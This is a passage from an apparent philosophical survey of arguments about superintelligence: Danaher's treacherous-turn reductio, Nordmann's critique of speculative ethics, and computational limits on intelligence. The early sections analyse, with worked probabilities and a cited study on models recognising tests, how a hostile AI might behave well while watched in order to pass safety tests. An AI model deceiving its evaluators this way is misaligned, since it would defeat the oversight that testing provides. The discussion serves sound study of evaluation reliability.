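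The comparison with Hume is the weaker of these reasons. Hume's doubt applies equally to every regularity, so it gives us no special reason to distrust any one of them. But a machine that wanted to leave the box, unlike the sun that rises each morning, would have a motive to behave well while we were watching. In Danaher's everyday example, he pretends to have no interest in a colleague's research so that the colleague will tell him about it and he can steal the ideas. The colleague would be wise to consider this possibility, and could do so without doubting induction.

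Danaher says that if the reductio succeeds, people could still worry about AI, including deceptive AI, but should have more confidence in cautious testing and give less weight to Bostrom's stranger scenarios. He connects this with a complaint by Richard Loosemore, a critic of Bostrom's position. Some writers fear that a superintelligence with the goal of maximising human pleasure would put everyone on a dopamine drip. Loosemore thinks a machine that understood its goal so badly would not be superintelligent.

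### Or a reason to worry more?

Danaher's other conclusion is that Bostrom's view applies *a fortiori*, with even greater force than Bostrom realises. Perhaps Bostrom's scenarios seem outlandish only because we judge them by what beings like us could do. A superintelligence could consider many more options than we can, and we have little idea how likely it would be to choose any of them. If so, Bostrom is right to take such scenarios seriously but should be much more worried than he is. Danaher says we should then stop all AI research and hope that no existing machine has already made the turn.

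Some people who take the risk seriously would object that this ignores the benefits of AI. Danaher replies that if a machine can deceive us for long enough, we can't be sure its apparent benefits are real. We might know that a medicine it designed had cured us, but not whether the machine's overall effect over the coming decades would be good.

The second of his three differences makes this conclusion more plausible. If God made everything, it would be odd to say that nothing we observe is evidence of God's intentions. Engineers who observe a machine in an artificial environment have much less evidence of its intentions, so more distrust seems reasonable.

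Danaher doesn't choose between the two conclusions. He grants many of the claims of people who fear AI, and says he writes from sympathy and wants to "debug" their argument rather than ridicule it. He thinks both sides need to say what modal standard they are using and why it is appropriate.

Häggström, who takes Bostrom's concerns seriously, discussed the paper on his blog in June 2015. At first he thought the parallel was unfair, because sceptical theists hold that we can't trust appearances now, whereas Bostrom describes a problem people would face only if a superintelligence existed. Then he read Danaher's suggestion that one might already exist and be hiding. He called the parallel highly worrying and did not know what to make of it.

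The writer Kaj Sotala objected that we know a lot about how existing systems work, so we can be fairly confident that none of them is secretly plotting. Danaher conceded this in a summary of his paper for IEET, a think tank on the ethics of technology, and said he had pushed the point too far. But he still thought we wouldn't know what to look for as machines became more capable, and that we could easily create a treacherous one without noticing.

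### Ten tests

Both of Danaher's conclusions treat the treacherous turn as all or nothing, so that we must either dismiss it or stop trusting tests. A simple calculation shows that there are positions in between. Suppose a machine has a 10% chance of being hostile. Engineers give it ten independent tests, and a safe machine would have a 99% chance of passing each one, since even safe machines sometimes make mistakes.

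If there were 100,000 such machines, 90,000 safe and 10,000 hostile, about 81,400 of the safe ones would pass all ten tests. If a hostile machine had a 50% chance of passing each test, only about ten would pass them all, and a machine with a perfect record would have about a 0.01% chance of being hostile. But if a hostile machine had a 95% chance of passing each test, nearly 6,000 would have perfect records, and a perfect record would lower the chance that a machine is hostile only from 10% to about 7%.

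| Hostile machine's chance of passing each test | Its chance of passing all ten | Chance that a machine with a perfect record is hostile |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 80% | 11% | 1.3% |
| 95% | 60% | 7% |
| 99% | 90% | 10% |
| 100% | 100% | 11% |

The starting figures are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. How informative the tests are depends on how often a hostile machine would pass them compared with a safe one. If both pass equally often, the tests provide no evidence. If hostile machines never make mistakes and safe ones sometimes do, a perfect record makes it slightly more likely that the machine is hostile.

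Wykstra's needle illustrates the same principle. He and Timothy Perrine later restated the requirement in terms of probability, partly to answer the objection that it would rule out ordinary induction. Roughly, evidence meant to move someone from doubt to belief should have had less than a 50% chance of turning up if the belief were false. On the figures above, a hostile machine has a 0.1% chance of passing all ten tests in the first row and a 60% chance in the third. A perfect record therefore meets the requirement in the first row but not in the third.

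More tests can help if they are independent. If hostile machines pass each test 95% of the time, it would take 59 tests to bring the chance of hostility below 1%. But a machine that recognises one test may well recognise the next. If half of the hostile machines recognise every test and pass as often as safe ones do, while the other half pass each test only 50% of the time, the chance of hostility after ten tests is about 5.3%. Even a thousand more tests will hardly change it, because the early tests expose nearly all the machines that can't recognise a test, and further tests can't distinguish the remaining hostile machines from safe ones.

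Philosophers of religion have noticed the same effect. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, sunrise and sunset count against a version of heliocentrism in which the Earth always keeps the same side towards the sun. Once we have ruled that version out, further sunrises don't count against the version in which the Earth spins. Perrine and Wykstra argue that seemingly pointless evils may likewise count against a God who always explains why suffering is necessary, but that more such evils don't count against a God whose reasons are usually beyond us.

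The calculation weakens both of Danaher's conclusions. The reductio assumes that taking the treacherous turn seriously means distrusting Watson, but how much we should distrust a machine also depends on how likely it was to be hostile before the tests. If engineers could tell from Watson's design that the chance of its being a hidden superintelligence was one in a billion, completely uninformative tests would leave that chance unchanged. Sotala in effect makes the same point. As for the a fortiori argument, if tests are useless, good results can't reassure us, but that alone doesn't make hostility any more probable than it was at the start. To justify stopping all AI research, someone would have to show that the starting probability was high enough, given what is at stake.

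Danaher says in a footnote that an infinitesimal probability of an existential catastrophe need not be taken seriously, but that a probability of 5% or 10% may be enough. A hostile machine wouldn't always cause a catastrophe, so the figures in the table aren't directly comparable with his. But if it usually did, the difference between a 50% and a 95% pass rate could determine whether the remaining risk was worth acting on.

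We can't tell which row of the table we are in from the bare possibility of a treacherous turn. That possibility means only that a hostile machine's chance of passing is above zero, which is true in every row. Bostrom goes further and gives a reason why a hostile machine would try to pass. But it would pass reliably only if it could tell that it was in a test, work out what the testers wanted to see and keep up the act. Researchers can investigate whether particular machines have these abilities.

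Researchers have begun to measure the first of these abilities. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) found that leading language models can tell tests from real use well above chance, and that the newest models tested from each of three major companies did so better than the older ones. The study did not measure whether models act on what they recognise.

In 2015 it seemed absurd to suppose that an existing system might know engineers were testing it, but that is no longer absurd. The reductio therefore can't rely on the general record of successful testing, because most of that record comes from machines that couldn't recognise a test. Anyone who infers that a model is safe from its good behaviour now has to give some reason to think it would behave the same way if it believed nobody was testing it.

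The findings give much less support to the a fortiori argument. A safe machine can recognise a test as well as a hostile one can, so recognition is no evidence of hostility. It makes a high pass rate for hostile machines more credible, but doesn't change the starting probability that a machine is hostile. It also doesn't support Bostrom's more elaborate scenarios, such as the machine that sacrifices itself to help its successor. That machine would also have to care about what happens after its destruction and predict what its designers would build next. Danaher's question about the standard of possibility is as pressing for such scenarios as it was in 2015.

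## Objections to reasoning from an imagined future

Danaher's complaint about low standards of possibility resembles an earlier one in the ethics of nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. In *If and Then*, the philosopher and historian of science Alfred Nordmann (2007) criticised writers who debate the rights and wrongs of imagined technologies as if they already existed. He focused mainly on human enhancement, including implants that expand the mind, new senses and immortality. He said little about machine intelligence, but others have since made similar objections to arguments about superintelligence.

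### How the "if" disappears

Nordmann writes that "an imagined future overwhelms the present" when a statement begins with a technology somebody might develop and ends with a consequence that supposedly needs attention now. In one of his examples, if machine intelligence leads to machines that act more and more on their own, we need to change our criminal codes to hold machines responsible. By this reasoning, legislators should act because of something that may never happen.

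Nordmann calls this a "foreshortening of the conditional" and illustrates it with research on ageing. He accepts that if we could ever conquer ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounts to murder. In the foreshortened version, anyone who doubts that research can deliver immortality within a relevant time is complicit in murder. This turns a question for people in an imagined future into an accusation against people today, regardless of how likely the research is to succeed.

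Suppose that if A happens, we will have to do B. We can't conclude that we have to do B, or even prepare for it, until we know something about how likely A is and what the preparation would require.

Nordmann contrasts this with the debate about global warming, in which people asked whether the trend was real, whether it would continue and what could stop it. Those are questions about the "if", and we can investigate them by looking at the past and present. People could instead have argued that if the trend continues, the Netherlands will be under water within decades, and then worked out an ethics for life under water.

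Extrapolating a trend can lead people to treat a hypothetical future as fact. Nordmann quotes draft minutes from a workshop on devices that let paralysed patients spell out words by concentrating. The patients' speed had risen from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 bits, or about five letters, a minute in 2006. According to the draft, they might approach the speed of natural speech by 2020 at a similar rate of progress. Nordmann objects that faster spelling, however accurately measured, isn't a step towards reading thoughts, because nobody has established that thoughts are objects in the brain that a device could pick up.

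Another way is to shift the burden of proof. In a 2006 essay, Bostrom wrote that assuming AI is impossible or thousands of years away seems at least as unwarranted as assuming the opposite. He added that anyone who imagines 2050 without human-level AI is making a big assumption that "could well turn out to be false". Nordmann accuses him of inferring that two outcomes are equally probable because neither is certain. This is a little unfair, since what Bostrom wrote doesn't imply equal odds. But "could well" does imply a substantial chance, and the quoted passage gives no reason to think there is one.

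Nordmann also complains that many promises about nanotechnology mistake what the laws of nature allow for what people can build. He thinks such promises do harm because ethical concern is a scarce resource. While ethicists debated machines that read thoughts, he says, doctors were already using electrodes deep in the brain to treat tremors and depression, with disturbing effects on patients' movements and moods.

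Nordmann objects to imagined cases only when people present them as foresight. Philosophers can learn from imagining an evil demon or a brain in a vat because they don't have to believe that either exists. Likewise, we can learn something about our values by asking what we would change about ourselves if we could change anything, whether or not the technology ever exists.

### Roache's defence of speculation

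The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied in 2008 that the issue of speculation is a distraction. She argued that if ethicists avoided every scenario that seemed too speculative, scientific progress would go ahead without ethical guidance, and some of the most important ethical projects would be ruled out. In her view, ethicists should choose the work that would do most to promote what is valuable, rather than focus on the issues that are current or most likely to arise.

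Likelihood still matters on this view, but so do the stakes. Roache points out that ordinary cost-benefit analysis can justify preparing for a very unlikely outcome if it would be bad enough. A rule of considering only "credible" threats would miss some of these cases.

This is a good answer to the complaint about scarce attention, since the most urgent problem isn't always one we already have. But it doesn't justify the foreshortened conditional, which leaves out the probability that cost-benefit analysis needs. Roache mentions the worry that speculation makes remote scenarios seem more probable than they are, but doesn't find it a compelling case against speculation. She seems right, because the worry is a reason to state a scenario's probability rather than to stop discussing it.

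Later defenders have tried to describe careful speculation. Johnson and Romanis (2023), in *The relationship between speculation and translation in Bioethics*, want writers to say that they are speculating, to base the scenario on solid science, and not to assume that a technology is inevitable or desirable. They give the example of doctors in a country where the next government might restrict abortion or expand access to it. Nobody knows who will win the election, but ethicists can usefully work out conditional advice for each outcome, and doctors will follow only the part that turns out to apply.

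### The objection in the AI debate

The philosopher Luciano Floridi similarly accuses people who believe in an intelligence explosion, whom he calls the Church of Singularitarians, of passing off a logical possibility as a plausible one. In *Should we be afraid of AI?*, he grants that true AI is logically possible but calls it "utterly implausible". By true AI he means something like HAL, the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

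Floridi makes the point most sharply in a newspaper article, *Humans have nothing to fear from intelligent machines*. He agrees with the physicist Stephen Hawking's warning that full artificial intelligence could end the human race, but replies that the appearance of the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse could too. Both warnings can be true as conditionals, but neither is a reason to worry until we have some reason to expect its condition to be met.

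The comparison with horsemen shows that Hawking's sentence isn't enough by itself. It doesn't show that the two cases are otherwise alike, since engineers are trying to build more capable AI and nobody is trying to build horsemen. To call AI implausible, Floridi also has to claim that we have no idea how to begin engineering it, partly because we understand so little about how our own brains work.

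Chalmers had already answered a similar argument from the AI researcher Igor Aleksander, who thought that building something more intelligent than ourselves would require complete self-knowledge. Chalmers replied that machine learning and artificial evolution might take a quite different route to intelligence, so designers might not need to understand human intelligence first. Floridi's example of the state of AI was Tay, a chatbot that learned to post hateful messages and that Microsoft withdrew after 16 hours. Less than a decade later, engineers had trained general-purpose language models that could write, program and answer questions across many fields, without first working out how brains do these things. This supports Chalmers's reply and weakens the particular reason Floridi gave for dismissing superintelligence, though it doesn't make superintelligence likely.

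Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher sympathetic to the idea of a singularity and so part of the group Floridi was criticising, made the same complaint in 2015. He objected that Bostrom's case slides from the claim that a disastrous superintelligence is possible to the claim that one is likely. The orthogonality thesis can't justify that step, since it concerns only what is possible. Someone who thinks disaster is unlikely also needs to show more than that a harmless superintelligence is possible. Both claims about likelihood depend on knowing more about the goals that developers' methods tend to produce.

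### A review of 81 papers

In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology look for this pattern in academic writing on existential risk from AI. They cite Nordmann's phrase and ask which unstated assumptions make such futures seem plausible. In September 2024 they searched the academic databases Scopus and Web of Science for work that linked AI with terms such as "existential risk", "human extinction" and "rogue AI". The search produced 233 results. They removed duplicates, screened the abstracts and dropped articles that didn't meet their criteria, which left 81. At least two of the three reviewers read each one.

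They asked how the papers define AI and risk, how they handle time and probability, and what they assume about the surrounding world. Many papers compare machines with humans, and a large share define dangerous AI by consciousness, sentience or autonomy without showing how a machine would acquire them. Estimates of dates and probabilities are common. Hardly any papers discuss the chips, data centres, investment and politics that AI development depends on, though Thorstad's is one of the few exceptions.

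Bareis and colleagues worry that a precise figure makes a guess seem objective. They list questions for readers to ask, such as whether an author has switched from AI to artificial general intelligence partway through, and whether the author's organisation gains from the attention. They want the debate to move from the worst imaginable outcomes to the present conditions those outcomes would depend on, much as Nordmann wanted people to examine the "if".

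Their review is better evidence about how people argue than about what will happen. They conclude that the futures in these papers are closer to "wishful worries" than to plausible paths policymakers should prioritize. Better arguments for the same futures might exist elsewhere, since they acknowledge that their databases don't cover every publication or point of view. They report most of their findings with words like "many" and "almost no", so a reader can't tell exactly how common each fault is. Their most useful finding is the lack of discussion of chips and investment, which researchers can measure and which could slow or stop an intelligence explosion.

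### Five likely steps

A little arithmetic shows why the "if" matters even when every step of a story seems likely. Suppose a disaster requires five things to happen:

1. People build human-level AI.
2. It leads to AI beyond the most intelligent human.
3. That leads to superintelligence.
4. The superintelligence has goals that conflict with ours.
5. Nobody manages to stop it.

Suppose, for illustration, that a prediction depends on five steps, and that each has a 60% chance of happening if all the earlier ones have happened. The chance that the first two both happen is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. The chance falls to about 22% for three steps, about 13% for four, and about 8% for all five. A writer who says "this will probably happen" at each step, and then treats it as settled, will end up believing in an unlikely outcome.

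| Chance of each step, given the earlier ones | Chance of all five | Chance of all ten, if there are ten |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 60% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 80% | 33% | 11% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% |

The same arithmetic can mislead in the other direction, because a sceptic can make almost any event look improbable by dividing the story into more steps and giving each a middling chance. If a step with a 60% chance is split into two equally likely steps, each should get about 77%, because 0.77 × 0.77 is about 0.6. Giving each 60% would cut the chance of the original step to 36% without justification.

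The steps may also support one another. If people have built a machine more intelligent than any human, they have probably found a method that can still be improved, which makes the third step more likely. Each figure therefore has to be the chance of a step given that the earlier steps have happened. The product covers only one route to disaster. If a second, independent route also had an 8% chance, the chance of at least one happening would be about 15%.

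### Small chances of very large effects

Someone who accepts the 8% can reply that it is more than enough to justify some work, since few people would board a plane with an 8% chance of crashing. Chalmers made a similar argument when two of his commentators suggested that other topics deserved more attention than the singularity. Drew McDermott named environmental catastrophe followed by nuclear war, and Daniel Dennett named our dependence on the internet. Chalmers answered that a topic can be important even if another is more important. If there is even a 1% chance of a singularity in the next century, he thought, at least a hundred people should be thinking hard about it now, which would leave thousands to think about the internet and millions to think about the environment.

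Suppose an event has a 1% chance of killing all eight billion people, and the hundred researchers could reduce that chance only to 0.999%. That reduction would still save 80,000 lives on average. Chalmers says that the researchers' thinking may not improve the outcome, but that we can't judge whether it will until somebody has done a good deal of it.

This reasoning has no natural stopping point. Some writers count all the people who might ever live, as well as those alive now. If there could be a million times as many of them, a chance of one in a hundred million would deserve as much effort as the 1% chance did before. With a larger imagined population, an even smaller chance would justify the same effort. Anyone who can describe big enough stakes can then claim our attention for almost any story, and its probability hardly matters.

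Any threshold below which we ignore risks looks arbitrary, and people could evade it by dividing one serious risk into many tiny ones. A more promising reason to limit the weight we give tiny chances is that we usually can't tell whether our efforts would make them smaller or larger. People who study superintelligence might make it safer, but they might also help somebody build it sooner. If the chance is one in a hundred million, nobody has evidence good enough to say which effect would be greater.

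Chalmers's own example avoids the worst of the problem, because a 1% chance isn't tiny and a hundred researchers aren't many. But his claim is also conditional on that chance. In the table, giving each of the five steps a 40% chance yields about 1%. Someone who gives each step 25% arrives at about 0.1%, and would need a further argument for the hundred researchers. The evidence for the steps determines whether 1% is as hard to reject as his word "even" suggests.

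### Lazar's technological horizon

In 2025, the philosopher Seth Lazar proposed limiting such reasoning to a "technological horizon", which contains the possible worlds that we can understand reasonably well from what we know about present AI and society. Within that limit, he defends what he calls anticipatory ethics, the attempt to identify a technology's ethical problems early enough to change its design. His idea resembles van Inwagen's view that our judgements of possibility get worse with distance, but Lazar measures the distance from today's machines and institutions.

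The imagined AI must be a plausible extension of existing systems, because otherwise almost anything could follow and we would have no way to influence its design. The society around it must also stay roughly as it is now, or we would have to imagine a new one as well as a new machine.

Within the horizon, Lazar looks for features of a system that would make particular harms or benefits more likely, rather than trying to predict how everything will turn out. His main example is the language model agent, a system that uses a language model to carry out complicated tasks without direct supervision. Such agents might stall because they aren't reliable enough, learn to do whatever a competent person can do on a computer, or far surpass people. Lazar puts all three futures inside the horizon. He expects capable agents to concentrate power further in an economy that large technology platforms dominate,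 and he presents this as one hazard that designers and regulators could reduce.

He cites research on discrimination by machine-learning systems as evidence that the method works. He thinks this discrimination has so far done less harm than the literature might have led people to fear, because researchers warned about it early and proposed remedies. He may be right, but this is hard to check, because there would also have been little harm if the problem was never going to be serious.

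Lazar then asks whether the horizon can include what he calls transformative AI, which would quickly change nearly every part of society and have unprecedented abilities that we can't anticipate in detail. He thinks looking beyond the horizon is generally a bad strategy, because speculation there may be limited only by logic and the laws of nature, and we would usually do better to wait for more evidence. But he suspects that transformative AI falls within the horizon. He sees a real chance that it will arrive within a decade, probably from the companies that lead the field now and with a design broadly like that of today's systems. He also expects the large-scale structure of society to still be recognisable then. He accepts that reasonable experts disagree, and says that anyone who rejects these assumptions should also reject anticipatory ethics for transformative AI.

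Lazar describes three ways of doing anticipatory ethics for transformative AI. The most cautious is to examine a company's vision on its own terms. If a company says it wants to build a safe superintelligence, we can ask how citizens would keep democratic control over it. Nordmann could accept that question, since he thought it fair to examine the visions behind research that people are already funding. Lazar thinks this method is limited. A bolder one is to look for assumptions in our political theories that would no longer hold. These theories assume that people have roughly similar abilities and depend on one another, but a software agent might be able to copy itself, split in two or merge with another. The most ambitious method is to work out a moral or political theory for a society that has transformative AI. Lazar admits that this is especially hard, and thinks it is better justified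 if we explain how our society would become that one than if we only imagine the result. Still, he suggests that revolutionary times may call for more ambition than philosophers have recently shown.

Lazar's case for including transformative AI is weakest where he infers that future systems will be predictable because their design will resemble that of existing ones. He compares future systems with DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model whose basic architecture resembles that of the much earlier GPT-2. Yet he also recalls that in 2022 many people thought real competence with language would require human-level general intelligence, so they didn't expect that systems with a familiar architecture would soon have that competence.

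An intelligence explosion makes this problem worse. The first AI systems to do most of the designing of their successors may well resemble present ones, and Lazar's method could help us think about supervising them. But superintelligence is supposed to come after many rounds of redesign. Even if each generation closely resembles the one before it, the last might have little in common with the first. By then the machines may also have changed society, which Lazar's method needs to assume stays the same.

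## Limits drawn from the theory of computation

Theorems about computation apply to every program, including programs nobody has written yet. They can therefore cover a machine produced by many rounds of redesign, even though nobody can describe such a machine in detail. This is why several critics of the singularity claim have looked for a proof that would rule out superintelligence or at least limit it.

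### Problems that no program can solve

The best-known theorem of this kind concerns the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will eventually stop on a given input. A proof that goes back to Alan Turing's work in 1936 shows that no program can do this correctly in every case. If one could, we could write a second program that uses the first to predict whether the second will stop, and then does the opposite. The first program's prediction would be wrong, so no such program can exist. Computer scientists call problems like this undecidable.

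The AI researcher Toby Walsh argued in a 2016 paper that the singularity may never be near. He didn't deny that AI could pass the human level, but he doubted that runaway growth would follow. One of his six reasons was that "no amount of growth in performance will make undecidable problems decidable". Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, agrees, but replies that a machine can be superintelligent without solving such problems, and that there are plenty of solvable problems at every level of difficulty. He also hopes that other kinds of computer might escape some of the limits. But quantum computers won't help with undecidable problems, because an ordinary computer with enough time and memory can compute anything they can.

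Selmer Bringsjord, a logician and AI researcher, tried to reach a stronger conclusion. In his commentary on Chalmers's paper, he called belief in the singularity logically brittle. He sorted machines by what they can compute. A Turing-level machine can compute whatever an ordinary computer could compute with unlimited time and memory. A super-Turing machine, if one is possible, would also solve some undecidable problems. Bringsjord argued that Turing-level machines can never create super-Turing ones, so a series that starts with ordinary AI can never reach superintelligence. He also argued that humans are super-Turing, in which case ordinary AI can't even reach the human level.

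The argument about superintelligence depends on the disputed premise that a much more intelligent system must belong to a higher computational class. Chalmers points out that if humans are Turing-level, then mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein all belong to the same class, and Bringsjord gives no reason to think any human is near the top of that class in intelligence. The theorem also applies only to machines that work with their own resources and digital inputs and outputs. If nature contains processes that no program can compute, a Turing-level AI might learn to build a super-Turing machine from them.

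The argument that computational limits keep machines below the human level works only if humans are super-Turing, meaning they can compute things no Turing machine can. Chalmers sees little reason to believe that. Even if it is true, his reply to Penrose still applies, since engineers might be able to use the same natural processes.

Sorting minds by computational class also hides most of the differences that matter here. A person with unlimited paper and patience could carry out any program by hand, one step at a time, and so could in principle compute whatever a laptop or a superintelligent program can. Yampolskiy mentions this equivalence as a reason some experts think the human level is special, but it does not help judge how far above that level a machine could go.

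In 2012 Bringsjord and two co-authors argued more modestly that people who expect a singularity are fideists, or believers on faith. They pointed out that it is consistent to suppose that humans are super-Turing while AI, and the process of creating it, are only Turing-level. AI would then never match us, so Chalmers's first premise is not certain. This is correct, but a consistent supposition can still be false, and this one gives us no reason to think the premise improbable. The charge of fideism also requires assuming that the case for a singularity meets the standard of neither strict proof nor good observational evidence, and that a belief which meets neither standard rests on faith. Vinge replied that strict proof is not much use outside mathematics, and that people planning for new technology often have to consider several scenarios and watch for signs of each.

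### Problems that take too long

Many problems that a program can solve in principle would take far too long in practice. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some program can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as n³ for size n. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a program can check a proposed solution that quickly.

For example, checking whether a given route through fifty towns is shorter than 1,000 kilometres is easy, but finding such a route may be much harder. Nobody has proved whether P equals NP. Most computer scientists expect that it doesn't. If they are right, no program can solve the hardest problems in NP in polynomial time.

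McDermott (2012), in *Theorem (informal statement)*, claimed that if P does not equal NP, there are no extendible methods, Chalmers's term for methods that people can easily improve to make more intelligent systems. The claim leaves open whether there are any if P does equal NP, so nobody can use it to predict an intelligence explosion.

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who both worked on the risks of advanced AI, replied that McDermott had formalised the wrong idea. His definition requires the program produced by each improvement to solve every problem in a certain class in polynomial time, the kind of time limit that defines P. An intelligence explosion requires only that machines come to far outperform people. Chalmers adds that he relies on extendible methods only to get from human-level AI to AI+, where a small improvement is enough. McDermott's conclusion could therefore be true of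 the methods he defines without ruling out the ones Chalmers needs.

The table gives the largest problem a machine could solve with each of three possible methods, which need 2ⁿ, 1.1ⁿ and n³ steps for a problem of size n.

| Steps available | 2ⁿ method | 1.1ⁿ method | n³ method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 59 | 434 | 1 million |
| 10^21 | 69 | 507 | 10 million |
| 10^24 | 79 | 579 | 100 million |

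With the 2ⁿ method, a million times as much computation raises the limit only from 59 to 79. This would slow a machine that tried to improve only by buying more hardware. But switching to a 1.1ⁿ method would raise the limit from 59 to 434 with no extra hardware. If P does not equal NP, nobody will ever find an n³ method for the hardest problems in NP, but the move from 2ⁿ to 1.1ⁿ might still be possible. In earlier work that he quotes in his reply to Walsh, Yampolskiy wrote that better solutions to such problems would come from more hardware and not from higher intelligence. The table suggests that he overstated the role of hardware.

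These results also concern exact answers to the hardest cases of each size. A delivery company can use a route that is 1% longer than the shortest possible one. People don't solve the hardest cases either, so a machine could plan routes far better than we do without solving them.

### A measure of intelligence with a maximum

The critics so far have looked for tasks that machines can't do. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, asks whether intelligence itself has a maximum. Marcus Hutter is an AI researcher who agrees with most of what Chalmers says, but thinks he avoided the question of what it would mean for intelligence to explode. Hutter uses a measure that he and Shane Legg published in 2007, in which intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The formula is:

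Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ

- π is the agent whose intelligence we want to measure.
- μ is an environment that a program could simulate and that rewards the agent for what it does.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment.

Suppose there were only three environments, with shortest programs of 1, 2 and 3 bits. Their weights would be ½, ¼ and ⅛. An agent that expects rewards of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 in them would score 0.4 + 0.125 + 0.0125, or about 0.54, out of a possible 0.875. Simple environments count for more because of Ockham's razor, the principle that we should favour simple explanations.

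An agent called AIXI gets the highest possible score on this measure. Roughly, it considers every program that could have produced what it has observed so far, gives shorter programs more weight, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. No real computer can run AIXI, but real machines could get closer and closer to its score. Hutter says that, taken at face value, this upper bound would make an intelligence explosion impossible.

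Hutter points out that in a world consisting only of tic-tac-toe, a player could reach perfection quickly, and after that more computing power wouldn't help. Chess also has a perfect strategy, which is to search every line of play to the end, but this takes so much computation that real programs can only approach it. Suppose perfect chess scores 1, and a program's intelligence I rises from 0.9 to 0.99 and then to 0.999. If we measure it by 1/(1 − I), the same program goes from 10 to 100 to 1,000, with no upper limit. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible for chess, so he doesn't think changing the scale produces a real explosion.

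Progress near the upper bound could still be important. Hutter suggests that among agents close to AIXI, a tiny lead might decide which one survives or gains power, as a fraction of a second can decide a race. The way the score weights environments makes this more plausible, because an environment whose shortest program is 1,000 bits long can add at most 2^(−1000) to an agent's score, even if it is the environment we care about most.

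Whether there is room for an intelligence explosion depends on how far human intelligence falls below AIXI's. Hutter doubts that people are close to AIXI's level but says he can't rule it out. The formula is little help in measuring this gap, because no program can calculate K for every environment and nobody knows how a person would do in all of them. He concludes that machines will probably be able to outperform people in a wider range of environments, but that it is unclear whether this would count as an intelligence explosion.

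### Who would notice?

Hutter also asks who could observe an explosion. He imagines a society of intelligent programs in a simulated world that runs on ever more computing power. If the extra power speeds up the whole world evenly, the inhabitants' thoughts and surroundings speed up together, so they notice nothing unless they can see the outside world, which appears to slow down.

People outside see the opposite. At first they can record what happens and play it back in slow motion, but they fall further behind until their equipment can't keep up. The inhabitants also have good reason to compress their information to save memory, and perfectly compressed information is indistinguishable from random noise. In the end, people outside might see nothing they could recognise as intelligence.

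Chalmers thinks an explosion would be easier to notice than this. The inhabitants could probably compare themselves with some processes that hadn't sped up, and better algorithms would make their thinking different as well as faster. People outside might interact with the expanding society for a while, or it might kill them.

The effect of extra computing power depends heavily on how it is used. If it only adds more inhabitants, none of them becomes more intelligent, although the society might, as an ant colony seems cleverer than an ant. If it speeds up the inhabitants but not their surroundings, they can think longer about each thing they observe and should make better decisions. But Hutter suspects that this improvement has a limit, since thinking longer about an observation doesn't add to the evidence it provides.

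### No free lunch

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel argues that superintelligence is easy to define but impossible to build. He draws on the "no free lunch" theorems of David Wolpert and William Macready, which imply that, if every possible problem counts equally, an algorithm that outperforms another on some problems must do worse on others.

For example, you might see the first two bits of a three-bit string and have to guess the third. Each opening pair begins two of the eight possible strings, one ending in 0 and the other in 1. Any rule, such as guessing that the third bit matches the second, is therefore right for exactly four of the eight.

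Hoel proposes that getting better at some things makes a mind worse at others, a broader principle than the theorem, which he doesn't rely on directly. He compares superintelligence with an organism that withstands more heat than bacteria from deep-sea vents, multiplies faster than any other bacterium and hunts better than a pack of orcas. We can describe such an organism, but evolution could never produce it. He expects many kinds of intelligence, each good in its own niche, and no single mind that is best at everything. In a later update, he granted that individual systems now do very well at many tasks and said he expects human-equivalent AI in his lifetime, but he still doubts superintelligence.

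The theorem is no obstacle, because the real world isn't an average over all possible problems. In a world where the sun keeps rising every day, a rule that predicts the last outcome will repeat does much better than the opposite rule. Hutter's measure gives more weight to simple environments for a similar reason, so agents can get very different scores on it.

Hoel's broader principle is more plausible, since a brain of fixed size can't be the best at everything. But a mind has to give up one ability to improve another only once it is using its resources as well as it can. Humans are better than lizards at a huge range of problems. Hoel assumes that humans are already near the point where any further gain requires a loss elsewhere, and nobody has shown this. A machine can also use more hardware, or run one program for chess and another for poker. Hoel also sets the target too high, because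 a superintelligence has to be far better than people at most cognitive tasks, not better than every specialist at every task.

### Systems too complex to model

Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith think that even human-level AI is impossible. They use the common term artificial general intelligence, or AGI, for a machine whose intelligence is as general as a person's. Landgrebe and Smith (2019), in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, argued from human conversation:

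1. There can be no mathematical model of the way people behave in dialogue.
2. So no program can implement one.
3. A machine must be able to emulate this behaviour to have AGI.
4. So there can be no AGI.

Engineers have since trained language models that hold long conversations on almost any subject. This counts strongly against the argument if emulating dialogue means conversing competently. Landgrebe and Smith have a stricter standard in mind. In *Why machines do not understand* (2023), they hold that a machine can at best partially emulate the human mind and body, as a weather forecast partially emulates the weather.

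*Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2025), now in a second edition with its core unchanged, develops the argument for the whole brain. They argue that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software, which requires a mathematical model that can predict that system's behaviour. In their view, nobody can make such a model because the brain is a complex system. In a review of the book, Simon (2023) lists features of complex systems. A steady supply of energy keeps them from settling down, the boundary between them and their surroundings keeps changing, and they are chaotic, so small differences at the start can lead to large differences later.

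Chaos limits prediction. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, an error of one part in a million takes about twenty days to grow as large as the quantity being measured. Measuring a thousand times more precisely adds only ten days. But a program can simulate a realistic storm without predicting next month's weather, and it can likewise give a good answer without predicting what a particular person would say.

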